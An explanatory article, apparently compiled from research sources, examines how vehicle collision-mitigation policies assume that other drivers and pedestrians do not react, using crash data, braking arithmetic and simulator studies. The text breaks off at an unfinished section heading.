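# Collision-mitigation policies and the assumption that other road users do not react

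## The assumption that other road users do not react

A collision-mitigation policy is a rule, planner or learned controller that brakes or steers a vehicle in the last seconds before a crash to avoid it or make it less severe. Engineers who train, run or test such policies often assume that the other driver, rider or pedestrian will carry on as before, whatever the vehicle does. This simplification is called the non-reactive assumption.

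One example is a crash near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on the morning of 23 January 2026. A driverless Jaguar operated by the robotaxi company Waymo was travelling at 17 mph past a line of cars standing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth car in the line, ran across the road in front of that car and came into the Jaguar's path from behind a large SUV. The Jaguar braked but struck her near its front-right headlight, and she reported minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives this preliminary account. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at contact below 6 mph. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, braking from 17 mph to 6 mph removes about seven-eighths of it.

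Stopped cars filled the lane to the Jaguar's left, so it had little choice but to brake. If that lane had been empty, the car could have braked in a straight line or steered left to pass behind the girl as she ran to the right. A simple program would choose between these by assuming that she keeps running in the same direction at the same speed. She would then be a metre or two further right when the car arrives, and the space behind her would be free. This calculation leaves out the possibility that she sees the car and freezes or turns back. In the field's terms, the car is the ego vehicle, the one whose policy makes the choice, and the girl is one of the other road users.

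### From emergency braking to learned steering

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the most common collision-mitigation policy. Sensors track whatever is ahead, and when a crash looks imminent, the system brakes if the driver has not, or brakes harder if the driver is braking too gently. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), made AEB compulsory in 2024. In that rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the agency estimated that it would save at least 362 lives a year and mitigate about 24,000 injuries. Almost all new light vehicles in the United States now have some form of AEB, but 2025 models performed poorly in preliminary tests at high speed and in low light. On 24 November 2026 the agency therefore proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031, as announced in *Trump’s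 Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

Once an obstacle is closer than the car's stopping distance, braking alone cannot prevent a crash, but swerving sometimes can. Engineers usually use model predictive control to plan the swerve. Many times a second, the computer simulates the car's motion a short way ahead, searches for the steering and braking commands that minimize an objective function, carries out the first of them and starts again.

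Tyres make this search hard because slowing and turning share the same limited grip. If μ is the friction coefficient, F_z the load on the tyre and F_x the braking force, the sideways force left for steering is at most √((μF_z)² − F_x²), so a car that brakes at full grip cannot steer at all. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* that a path which clears the obstacle in theory may still send the car into a spin. A planner that models all this accurately may finish its calculations too late.

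Learned controllers do most of their computing in training, before they are used on the road. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in simulation and gradually learns to favour those that earn more reward. On the road it only has to run a small neural network. Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to overtake racing cars, then ran it unchanged in a one-tenth-scale car at a model intersection. Their best network avoided 60% of head-on collisions, against 10% for a model-predictive planner, and took 0.2 milliseconds per decision, against 13 for the planner. The planner also had to use a simplified, linear model of the car to run fast enough. Each percentage comes from ten trials, so the network's lead of ten percentage points in side collisions amounts to a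 single trial, and the gain in safety is much less well established than the gain in speed.

### Stopping distance and the last second and a half

A car travelling at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes take hold and a deceleration a after that, needs a distance of

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

to stop. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 9.8 m/s², about the best that dry asphalt allows, that comes to 12.6 metres. The second term grows with the square of speed, so it quadruples when speed doubles.

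Engineers often measure urgency in time rather than distance. Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed, which gives the time left until impact if nobody changes speed or direction. The definition therefore already assumes that other road users do not react. For a car heading for a stationary obstacle, the shortest TTC at which braking alone can prevent a collision is the stopping distance divided by v, or t + v/(2a). With the same brakes and delay, this is 0.9 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.7 seconds at 108 km/h.

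Ideally, a car with sideways acceleration a takes √(2y/a) seconds to swerve a distance y, whatever its speed. Swerving two metres at full grip takes about 0.64 seconds, so above roughly 45 km/h a swerve needs less warning than a stop. Real cars take longer to swerve because the body has to rotate before the tyres deliver their full sideways force, but at high speed swerving still needs less warning.

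Below a time to collision (TTC) of about 1.5 seconds, braking begins to fail and the choice of manoeuvre starts to matter. Simulation results are consistent with this arithmetic. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (Porav and Newman, 2019) cites results for an earlier learned controller, by Chae and colleagues, that could brake but not steer. It hit no crossing pedestrians at a TTC of 1.5 seconds, fewer than 1% at 1.3 seconds, 19% at 1.1 seconds and 61% at 0.9 seconds.

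### Putting a number on a crash

When contact is unavoidable, a policy needs some way to prefer one crash to another. The usual measure for people inside a car is delta-v, the change in the car's velocity caused by the impact:

Δv = |v_after − v_before|

If two cars stick together after a collision, conservation of momentum gives the first car a delta-v of m₂/(m₁ + m₂) times the closing speed, where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the first and second cars. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, two cars of equal mass each have a delta-v of 30 km/h. If one car is twice as heavy as the other, the lighter car's delta-v is 40 km/h and the heavier car's is 20 km/h. Hitting a pedestrian barely slows a car, so researchers use the car's impact speed instead for pedestrian collisions.

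Injury-risk curves turn these speeds into probabilities. Rosén and Sander fitted one to German records of 2,127 pedestrians in accidents between 1999 and 2007. With v in km/h, the risk of death in the form that Porav and Newman use is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v))

which works out at about 1.5% at 30 km/h, 8% at 50 and 35% at 70. For car occupants in frontal crashes Joksch proposed (Δv/71)⁴, with delta-v in miles per hour and the result capped at one. Halving the delta-v divides that risk by sixteen.

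A designer can use such curves directly as the quantity a policy tries to minimise, adding up the risk for everyone in the crash. If the policy instead receives a flat penalty for each person hit, hitting someone at 60 km/h counts the same as hitting them at 10 km/h, so once a crash is certain the policy has no reason to keep braking. Other designs use a cruder measure of harm. *How to Brake?* (2025), a study of emergency braking in a line of three vehicles, uses the square of the relative speed at impact. The curves are crude too. Speed is the pedestrian formula's only input, so it gives a child and a healthy adult the same risk.

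For two vehicles, all these costs depend on closing speed, which the other driver also affects. An oncoming driver who brakes before impact lowers the cost, just as the ego vehicle's own braking does. Under the non-reactive assumption, this reduction is zero.

### The assumption in symbols

Write o for the present state of the other road user (position, speed and heading), e for the state of the ego vehicle, and o′ for the other's state a moment later. In general the chance of each o′ depends on both parties: p(o′ | o, e). The non-reactive assumption drops the ego vehicle:

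p(o′ | o, e) = p(o′ | o)

Applied at every time step, the assumption means that nothing the ego vehicle does can change the other road user's future. That future can still be uncertain. A non-reactive model may assign a 10% chance that the girl in Santa Monica stops halfway, as long as that probability is the same whether the car brakes, swerves or keeps going. Extending her path at constant speed is a stricter special case, in which she has no chance of stopping.

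Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021), in *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, assume that the ego vehicle's actions affect only its own motion, while everything else in the simulated world follows its recorded track as if on rails. Because the recording supplies those tracks, they needed only a small model of how their own car moves. They divided the car's possible situations at each moment into a table of about 184,000 entries, then worked backwards from the end of the recording to calculate the value of every action in every entry. If the other cars had reacted, each action would have led to different traffic, and one table per moment would not have been enough. The researchers wrote that the assumption "clearly does not hold", in simulation or on the road, but their policy took first place on the leaderboard of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with a fortieth of the training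 data of the previous leader.

### Training, prediction and testing

The assumption can enter at three points in a policy's life, and a policy may meet it at one and not at the others.

The assumption usually enters training through log replay, a simulation in which other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. Log replay is easily confused with open-loop simulation, in which the ego vehicle also follows its recorded path and the policy's proposals are only compared with what the human driver did. In closed-loop simulation the policy drives and its actions change what it encounters next, but other road users may still be on replay. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), whose nuPlan benchmark draws on 1,282 hours of driving in four cities, therefore scores planners separately in open loop, in closed loop with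 replayed traffic, and in closed loop with cars that respond. Even in the last setting, pedestrians and cyclists stay on replay because the researchers found their behaviour too hard to model.

The road users in a replayed recording were reacting to the human who drove the recording car. A driver who slowed to let that car merge will slow again in the replay, even if the policy stays in its lane. Other simulators script the movements of road users. Porav and Newman trained their policy this way, and they state that other road users cannot brake or turn to avoid the collision.

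In *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026), the planner predicts that every surrounding vehicle will keep a constant speed and heading. It finds the points where those paths cross its own and computes a time to collision (TTC) for each. If any TTC falls below a threshold, the planner lowers its target speed step by step to zero. The prediction is the same whether or not the ego vehicle brakes, so the planner treats the other vehicles as if they do not react. The controller of Jiang and colleagues is more cautious because it looks for manoeuvres that stay safe under any disturbance within set limits. But these disturbances are errors in the vehicle model and bumps in the road, and they do not include the other road user changing their mind.

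Physical tests build in the assumption that other road users do not react. Under the US test procedure in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a car approaches a crossing pedestrian mannequin from a TTC of 4 seconds, or 56 metres at 50 km/h. An adult mannequin coming from the right must reach 5 km/h within 1.5 metres and stay within 0.4 km/h of that speed until the car stops, the mannequin leaves the car's path or the two touch. If the mannequin hesitated, the run would not meet the specification. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates cars for American buyers, uses a similar method. According to its *Front crash prevention*, a platform pulls the dummy across the road while a motor moves its legs.

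### Why engineers accept it

Physical tests use the assumption mainly for repeatability. Two cars' scores are comparable only if both cars faced the same pedestrian, and a motorized mannequin behaves the same way every time. In software, the assumption reduces computation, as the table of Chen and colleagues shows, and removes the need to model people. Such a model would have to be right about rare events, but human drivers cover hundreds of thousands of miles between incidents, so recordings contain few last-second reactions to learn from. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that a model trained on recordings has no data on what follows from actions that nobody in them took. An emergency swerve is very often such an action. A poor model of people could also do harm, for instance by teaching a policy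 to rely on courtesy that real drivers do not show.

The assumption is also cautious if every reaction helps, because a manoeuvre that avoids the crash without the other party's help should avoid it with help too. Waymo has described the assumption as conservative in its simulations of reconstructed crashes. But some reactions can make a crash more likely, as when the girl in the road turns back into the space that the car has steered for. Early evidence from simulated traffic is mixed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, found that replayed traffic inflated the overall collision rate, which errs on the safe side, but under-counted the collisions that the ego vehicle caused, which does not. Whether the assumption is cautious therefore needs to be tested, and depends on what people do in the last seconds before a potential crash.

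## What drivers and pedestrians do in the last seconds before a collision

Most drivers brake or steer before a crash, so the non-reactive assumption usually misdescribes their behaviour. But a sizeable minority do nothing, and many others act so late that the car has little time to slow down. There is much less evidence on pedestrians.

### Braking and steering before real crashes

Many cars have an event data recorder, which saves speed and pedal readings from the last few seconds before a crash. *Event Data Recorder Duration Study* (Chen, Tatem and Gabler, 2022) used such data from cars that ran into the vehicle ahead in the United States between 2000 and 2015. Of the 305 drivers with braking data, 237 pressed the brake before impact and 68 (22%) did not. In about three-quarters of the crashes, the brake was on for 2.5 seconds or less.

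These recorders show that a driver braked but not why, so someone who slows gently for a queue, looks away and then hits it counts as having braked. Chen and colleagues examined 1,510 recorders with braking data from several types of crash, and 1,180 of them took only one reading a second, which is coarse because some drivers respond within a second. Only 44 of the cars in rear-end crashes had any steering data.

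Other studies give very different shares of drivers who brake, steer or do not react. In a set of rear-end crashes studied by Lee and colleagues (2007), nearly half the drivers showed no discernible response, 40% only braked, and 6.7% braked and steered, as cited in the thesis *Estimation of driver control limitations and adaptation of intervention strategies* (Lundmark and Milevski, 2026). *Crashing Left vs. Right* uses data from SHRP2, a large American study that filmed volunteers' everyday driving. In 96 crashes on the left side of the volunteers' cars, 33% of drivers braked until they skidded, 26% braked and steered right, and 26% did not react. About a fifth of these crashes were with animals. On a test track, where another car unexpectedly entered an intersection, 94% of drivers on dry pavement both braked and steered.

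The gap is even wider between two studies of real crashes discussed in *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025), where one found that 32% of drivers took evasive action and the other found that 100% did. Johnson and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the quality of the data. No single percentage can therefore represent the share of drivers who react.

The recorder data also probably understate how often people react, because crash files leave out everyone whose reaction prevented a crash. Suppose that drivers who do nothing always crash, and that braking prevents the crash half the time. If 78% of the drivers who crashed had braked, then about 87% of all drivers in such conflicts must have braked. If braking works four times in five, the figure rises to about 95%.

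Measurements of how hard drivers brake also differ. In a test-track experiment that Lundmark and Milevski describe, 64 drivers unexpectedly met an obstacle blocking the whole road. The 11 who stopped in time averaged 0.48 g (4.7 m/s²), about half of what dry asphalt allows. In the Volvo crashes, by contrast, most drivers requested the maximum deceleration, though often too late to prevent the crash. Part of the difference may arise because Volvo's signal can include force that the brake system adds to the driver's own.

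Braking also tends to build up as the crash approaches. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, found that deceleration in reconstructed SHRP2 crashes grew during the last four seconds, but two existing programs that generate crashes for testing self-driving cars mostly made the other vehicle accelerate into the conflict.

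### Choosing between braking and swerving

Simulator and naturalistic studies both find that braking is the most common evasive response, as Guo, Xie and Keyvan-Ekbatani (2022) note in *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes*. The main exception is road departure crashes. In *A Preliminary Characterisation of Driver Manoeuvres in Road Departure Crashes*, Riexinger and Gabler (2018) found that steering was the most common response and braking the second most common, at 0.41 g on average.

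When another vehicle crosses the driver's path, what the driver does depends on the time available. Johnson and colleagues describe an early simulator experiment by Lechner and Malaterre (1991), in which a car pulled out from the right 2.0 to 2.8 seconds before the participant would reach it, then stopped in the participant's lane. Drivers with more time tended to brake, or brake and then steer right to pass behind the car. Those with less time more often swerved left, in front of it, usually without braking. Four out of five hit it. Weber and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern when participants drove a real car on a closed course while a headset showed them virtual traffic.

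Several researchers called swerving in front of the other vehicle irrational, because in their experiments that vehicle kept going and the swerve ended in a crash. Johnson and colleagues object that this judges drivers in hindsight. When drivers have to choose, they do not know whether the other car will stop, carry on or turn back. When Lechner and Malaterre recalculated their own trials with different movements by the obstacle, the number of collisions changed significantly.

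In a simulator study by Li, Rakotonirainy and Yan (2019), a pedestrian stepped out from the right. Participants either only braked or braked and swerved left, in the direction the pedestrian was walking. A planner that assumes the pedestrian keeps walking at a constant speed would be more likely to pass behind them.

In rear-end conflicts, drivers preferred braking when time to collision (TTC) was short, according to Johnson and colleagues' account of *Steering or Braking Avoidance Response in SHRP2 Rear-End Crashes and Near-Crashes* (Sarkar, Hickman and colleagues, 2021). In the crossing experiments, drivers swerved more when time was short. Whether a driver steers seems to depend on whether there is somewhere to go as well as how much time remains.

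### An oncoming car drifts into the lane

Johnson and colleagues, who work at Waymo and the University of Leeds, tested this idea with 64 British drivers in a fixed-base simulator. Each participant drove on the left of a suburban two-lane road at about 40 mph. After about 13 minutes of ordinary traffic, an oncoming car began to drift out of its lane 5.15 seconds before the two cars would have collided. It followed a fixed curve at a constant 40 mph whatever the participant did. Each participant saw only one such event, because people who have met one emergency expect another.

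The three groups differed only in how far the oncoming car came across.

| Variant | Path of the oncoming car | Way out | Avoided the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | Crosses the participant's lane towards the kerb | Right, towards the road centre | 19 of 21 |
| Medium | Enters the middle of the lane and heads straight for the participant | Unclear | 3 of 22 |
| Shallow | Stays near the centre line | Slightly left, towards the kerb | 20 of 21 |

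Every group had the same amount of time, so urgency alone cannot explain the results. In the steep variant, all but one participant steered right, and many braked first. In the shallow variant, most eased left, and only about a fifth braked. Drivers in the medium variant responded in many different ways. About half steered left at some point and around 85% steered right. Many of those who did both started left and then reversed. The three who escaped all steered right without braking, and two then ran off the road while trying to get back into lane.

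To explain the difference, the researchers calculated every position each car could reach over the next four seconds, then removed from the participant's set any position the oncoming car could also reach. The remaining positions formed an escape path that was safe under the assumed limits: the oncoming driver might steer back towards the proper lane at up to 4 m/s², but would not swerve further towards the kerb. On average, a safe path opened earliest in the shallow variant and 1 to 1.5 seconds later in the steep one. In the medium example they analysed in detail, no safe path opened, because the oncoming car could still have gone either way.

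The result of the calculation depends heavily on the assumptions made about the other driver. When the calculation allowed for the oncoming car swerving further, the escape path in the shallow variant opened much later. If the oncoming car had turned back in the medium variant, the three successful drivers would probably have crashed, and several of those who crashed would have escaped.

The simulator was basic and involved no real danger, so its crash rates should not be applied to real roads. The differences between the variants are better evidence because all three groups faced the same artificial conditions. They suggest that people choose a manoeuvre partly based on what they expect the other driver to do, and that they do badly when they don't know what to expect.

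### How long a response takes

Response time is the delay between a hazard becoming apparent and the start of braking or steering. In Lechner and Malaterre's intersection experiment, drivers took about 0.8 seconds to steer or release the accelerator and about one second to brake. Participants in Johnson and colleagues' study responded 3.5 to 4 seconds after the oncoming car began to drift, which left about 1.2 to 1.7 seconds before the projected collision.

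The drivers in Leeds probably responded later because the hazard developed more slowly, not because they were slower to react. A car that moves gradually towards the centre line is not clearly dangerous at first, whereas one that pulls out of a side road is. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula and colleagues, 2016) argues that drivers respond fairly quickly to visual cues that appear as the other vehicle grows in their field of view, rather than slowly to an earlier "hazard onset" chosen by a researcher. Drivers in more urgent situations responded sooner and increased their braking faster.

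In a simulator study that Lundmark and Milevski cite, drivers took between 0.92 and 4.21 seconds to go from first touching the brake to braking fully. They more often braked in stages when the situation was less urgent.

Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, found that drivers following another car looked away from the road less often and more briefly as time to collision (TTC) fell, but adjusted only modestly to how closely they were following. A driver close behind a car at the same speed has an infinite TTC and may feel free to look away just before that car brakes.

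Some crashes leave even an attentive driver almost no time to brake. *Evaluation of intersection crashes using naturalistic driving data* reports a median of 1.35 seconds between the event that triggered a crossing-path crash and the projected impact. A parked truck or vehicles in a nearer lane often blocked the driver's view. If a driver needs one second to start braking, 0.35 seconds remain. Full braking in that time cuts the car's speed by about 12 km/h, and braking at 0.48 g cuts it by about 6 km/h.

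Many experiments probably make people seem quicker to react than they are. Lechner and Malaterre found significantly shorter response times in repeated trials, and in one of Weber and colleagues' experiments participants crashed much more often in their first emergency than in the next seven.

### How models of emergency response work

Older models of emergency driving usually handle one kind of conflict or one part of the response, such as when braking starts. In many of them, the driver then carries out a fixed manoeuvre without correcting it. A more complete model has to explain when drivers abandon their current plan, what they do instead, and how their response changes as the situation develops. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) attempt this in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people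 and animals act to bring about the observations they expect and prefer. For a driver, these include staying in lane, keeping up speed and not crashing.

The simulation begins with what the driver can see. A vehicle of width W at distance d fills a visual angle of roughly φ = W/d. If the gap closes at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of

φ̇ = W·v / d²

As a driver closes in on another car, the angle φ that the car takes up in the driver's view grows at a rate φ̇, called looming. At a constant closing speed v, halving the distance d quadruples the looming, and dividing φ by φ̇ gives d/v, the time to collision (TTC). The simulated driver cannot detect looming below a set threshold, so it is late to notice a small speed difference when the other car is far away.

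The program then generates many possible paths for the other vehicle, some of them leading to a crash. It gives more weight to paths that obey traffic norms, such as staying in lane. Because the weights always add up to one, paths that break the norms get substantial weight once they are nearly the only ones physically possible. Until then, the simulated driver expects an oncoming car that has strayed to return to its lane.

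At each time step the program also scores how badly the current plan now fits the driver's preferences. This score is the surprise, and the program adds it up over time. Once the total reaches a threshold, the simulated driver discards the old plan. If the surprise s stayed constant, the delay would be

T = θ / (λ·s)

where θ is the threshold and λ sets how fast evidence accumulates. Doubling the surprise would halve the delay. This is why a car that brakes hard just ahead produces a quick response and a slow drift produces a late one.

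The program then samples new combinations of braking, accelerating and steering and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy, which combines how undesirable the expected outcomes are with how much the driver would learn. Removing the learning part made no meaningful difference in these conflicts, so the simulated driver in effect minimizes a penalty for collisions and their impact speed, lost speed, leaving the lane and harsh control. The program considers a limited number of options because people under time pressure cannot consider everything, and it allows 0.2 seconds for moving the foot between pedals. It carries out the first action and begins again.

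In one simulated case, two cars travel at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart, and the front one brakes hard. The driver behind takes 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to react, and 0.2 seconds to change pedals, so the rear car starts braking 1.4 seconds after the front car began to slow.

With the same settings for both kinds of conflict, the simulated drivers reproduced how human brake response times grow with the gap to the car ahead, and like people, they braked harder in more urgent situations. In copies of the three lane-incursion variants, they usually avoided a crash in the steep and shallow ones. They crashed in 65% of the medium runs, compared with 86% of human participants, and in 20% of the shallow runs, compared with one of 21 participants. Their steering response times were in the human range but did not vary between the variants as the participants'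 did.

Schumann and colleagues then removed parts of the model one at a time. Without the accumulation of surprise, the simulated drivers responded much too fast. In the shallow variant, they braked to a stop before they knew which way to steer, and usually got hit. When the model predicted a single certain path for the oncoming car, the simulated drivers avoided every crash in the lane-incursion tests. Without the preference for norm-abiding paths, they avoided every crash in the medium variant. Avoiding these crashes made both versions less accurate, because the model was meant to reproduce human behaviour and most humans crashed in the medium variant.

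These comparisons are weaker than an independent test because the researchers tuned the settings by hand to fit data from the same two kinds of conflict, and two of them also worked on the lane-incursion experiment. No human data cover following gaps as short as half a second, where some simulated drivers crashed. The simulated drivers' choices between braking and swerving behind a braking car have not yet been compared in detail with people's. The simulated driver also assumes that the other vehicle will not react to it, so, unlike a real driver, it cannot, for instance, flash its headlights to make an oncoming driver turn back.

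### Pedestrians

A crash recorder stores what the car did but nothing about the person in front of it. Driving experiments usually study the driver rather than the pedestrian. In Li, Rakotonirainy and Yan's simulator, for example, the pedestrian walked out at constant speed whatever the car did. Neither source shows what share of people stop, step back, run on or freeze, or how long they take to decide.

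Those shares matter because even a late reaction can move a pedestrian into or out of a gap that a planner has chosen. Suppose a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s notices a car 1.5 seconds away and, like the drivers at Lechner and Malaterre's intersection, needs one second to respond. She walks 1.4 metres before she responds, which leaves half a second. When the car arrives, she will be 2.1 metres from where she first noticed it if she walks on, 1.4 metres if she stops or freezes, 0.7 metres if she steps back, and 2.9 metres if she breaks into a run at 3 m/s. These positions span 2.2 metres, more than the width of a typical car. The true spread would be smaller because people cannot change speed instantly, and a slower response would narrow it further.

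### People who do not react

Some road users have no chance to react. Drivers whose view is blocked may see the other vehicle too late, and a driver about to be hit from behind is often looking away from the approaching vehicle. Others could have reacted but were distracted, asleep or drunk. Recorder data cannot distinguish these cases, so the 68 drivers who never braked may include some who saw nothing and others who saw the danger and froze. Riexinger and Gabler estimated that between 23% and 71% of road-departure crashes happened before a driver could have responded to a lane-departure warning. The range is wide because it is uncertain how fast people respond to such a warning.

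Another gap is that the lane-incursion and intersection experiments measured responders, the road users who have to deal with a danger, rather than initiators, whose unexpected actions create it. A collision-mitigation policy is often the responder itself, so it needs to predict the reaction of the initiator, such as a driver drifting over the centre line or a child running into the road. In the Leeds simulator, a computer steered the drifting car along its curve regardless of what the participant did, so the experiment cannot show whether a real drifting driver would have looked up, braked or swerved back into the space that the participant was steering for.

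## How a reaction changes the outcome of an evasive manoeuvre

Another driver's reaction can prevent a crash that the manoeuvre alone would not have avoided, or cause one that it would have. Reactions tend to help when they take the other road user away from the ego vehicle's path, and to harm when the ego vehicle was relying on the other road user to move out of the way. The cases below involve a car behind, a car crossing and a car approaching head-on. Their numbers are illustrative, and every car brakes at a constant rate once it starts.

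### A car close behind

The ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when it brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle. It stops in 15²/(2 × 8) = 14.1 metres, after about 1.9 seconds. Another car is following 15 metres behind at the same speed, so it has 15 + 14.1 = 29.1 metres to stop. If its driver never reacts, it covers that distance in 1.94 seconds and hits the stationary ego vehicle at 15 m/s.

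Now suppose that the driver brakes after a response time ρ. If both cars start at speed v with a gap g between them, and the follower brakes no harder than the ego vehicle, the follower stops in time when

ρ ≤ g/v + (v/2)·(1/a_e − 1/a_f)

where a_e and a_f are the decelerations of the ego vehicle and the follower. If the follower brakes at 7 m/s², the limit is 0.87 seconds.

| Follower's response time | Impact speed | Share of the unreactive impact's energy |
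|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | No crash (stops 1.0 m short) | 0% |
| 1.0 s | 5.3 m/s | 13% |
| 1.2 s | 8.4 m/s | 31% |
| 1.5 s | 11.5 m/s | 59% |
| Never reacts | 15 m/s | 100% |

With only two cars in one lane, braking by the follower always helps. It can also protect whoever is in front of the ego vehicle, because a weaker impact pushes the ego vehicle less far forward. Suppose the two cars have equal mass and stick together. If the follower doesn't react, both move at 7.5 m/s after the crash and slide about 7 metres with only the ego vehicle's brakes on. If the follower brakes after 1.0 second, they move at 2.7 m/s and slide about half a metre with both sets of brakes on. If the ego vehicle had stopped one metre short of a pedestrian, only the first crash would push it into her.

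Time to collision (TTC) is infinite while both cars travel at the same speed, so it gives no warning of this danger. Guo and colleagues describe a variant that adds a hypothetical disturbance to the leading vehicle's motion. If the leading vehicle is the ego vehicle and the disturbance is braking at 8 m/s², this variant gives the 1.94 seconds calculated above.

Some evidence suggests that automatic braking causes crashes of this kind. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, compared American crash rates in 2010–2014 for cars with optional safety systems and the same models without them. Cars with both a warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often, but other vehicles hit them from behind 20% more often. If the two kinds of crash were equally common without the systems, the combined rate would still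 fall by 15%.

The 20% increase might mean that the systems braked more abruptly than following drivers expected. However, cars with a low-speed system that braked without warning were hit from behind 12% less often. That system worked only up to 19 mph, and Cicchino compared the Volvos that had it with other makes of car, so neither figure shows conclusively how much automatic braking endangers the car behind.

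Carmakers warned of rear-end crashes when they asked NHTSA to soften its braking rule, which forbids any contact in the tests. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, submitted simulations in which a car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid a pedestrian who emerged from behind an obstruction. The group argued that a human driver behind the car could not respond that fast. Volkswagen added that pedestrians may change course and avoid the collision themselves, so a car that brakes early may cause a rear-end crash unnecessarily.

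In November 2024 NHTSA called these arguments largely speculative. It had too little data to estimate how often cars brake without cause, so it assumed the rate would stay the same under the new rule. It put the rule's benefits at 17 to 21 times its costs, and so judged that extra rear-end crashes were unlikely to outweigh the benefits. It also estimated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries and one more death a year. The question was still open two years later, when NHTSA proposed delaying the rule and asked the public for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking.

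Following cars increasingly brake automatically. Carmakers have now extended the technology to heavy pickups and vans of up to 10,000 pounds, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (Anowar, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 98 million vehicles in which automatic braking cut the rate of running into the vehicle ahead by 49%. It also cites evidence that snow, ice and speed limits of 70 mph or more are over-represented among the crashes that such cars still have.

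In their own study of 2,273 rear-end crashes in Texas, Anowar and colleagues found no link between forward-looking systems and injury to either driver. Readers might expect a link from the table above, since even a late reaction lowers the impact speed. The researchers interpret the result as a sign that these systems help mainly by preventing crashes. Their data contain only crashes that happened, so a system that prevented the milder crashes and made the severe ones less harmful could appear to have no effect on injuries.

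### A car crossing ahead

In the second case, the ego vehicle is again travelling at 15 m/s, and its front is 16.2 metres from the strip of road that another car is about to cross. After 0.2 seconds, it starts braking at 8 m/s². It needs 17.1 metres to stop, so it still reaches the strip, but braking delays its arrival from 1.08 seconds to 1.61 seconds and cuts its speed on arrival to 3.7 m/s.

The other car is approaching at 12 m/s, and its front is 12 metres from the ego vehicle's path. After reaching the path, it must travel another 6.3 metres, roughly its own length plus the ego vehicle's width, to clear it. If it keeps the same speed, it enters the path after 1.0 second and leaves it after 18.3/12 = 1.53 seconds, less than a tenth of a second before the ego vehicle arrives.

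If the other driver brakes at 7 m/s² after 0.7 seconds to avoid a crash, the braking causes a collision. The car is still in the way until 2.08 seconds, and the ego vehicle hits its side at 3.7 m/s. Accelerating at 3 m/s² after the same delay would have helped, because the car would have cleared the path at 1.45 seconds.

Braking keeps the other car out of the ego vehicle's path only if its response time is below

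TTC − v/(2a)

where TTC is the time until its front reaches the path, v its speed and a its deceleration. Here the limit is 1.0 − 12/14 = 0.14 seconds, too short for any human driver. A response later than about 1.07 seconds makes no difference, because the car has cleared the path by the time the ego vehicle arrives. Any response between these limits turns a near miss into a crash. Drivers in Lechner and Malaterre's intersection experiment took about one second to brake, and a driver who did so here would leave the last 30 centimetres of the car in the ego vehicle's way.

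The same reaction helps when the other car is slower. Suppose it crosses at 5 m/s from the same distance. The ego vehicle stops with its nose 0.9 metres into the other car's path, and a driver who never reacts hits it after 2.4 seconds. The limit on reaction time is now 2.4 − 5/14 = 2.04 seconds, so most attentive drivers would stop in time.

The ego vehicle is still right to brake in the first version. Without braking, it would have reached the other car's path after 1.08 seconds and hit that car at 15 m/s, whether or not the other driver braked after 0.7 seconds. If the ego vehicle brakes, the impact speed falls to 3.7 m/s when the other driver reacts, and there is no crash when the other driver does not.

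When two drivers approach the same spot, both may brake and neither gets out of the way. *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023) simulates two drivers merging into one lane on a collision course. Both brake at first. The driver on the left, who is going slightly faster by then, works out that only accelerating can reduce the risk and goes first, while the driver on the right keeps slowing until the danger has passed. They avoid a crash only because they have time to settle who goes first, whereas in the crossing case above, the ego vehicle arrives 1.6 seconds after the conflict begins.

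Most experiments on emergencies pair one human driver with a programmed vehicle, so they cannot show how two people's choices affect each other. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023) reports an experiment in which two participants, hidden from each other by a screen, drove in the same simulated merge. They gained control only when their cars left a tunnel, on course to collide if both kept their speed. The starting positions and speeds varied across 11 conditions. Participants were asked to hold their initial speed but avoid a collision, which carried a 20-second penalty. The task is closer to an ordinary merge than to an emergency, but the danger depends on both drivers, as it does on a real road.

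### An oncoming car that steers back

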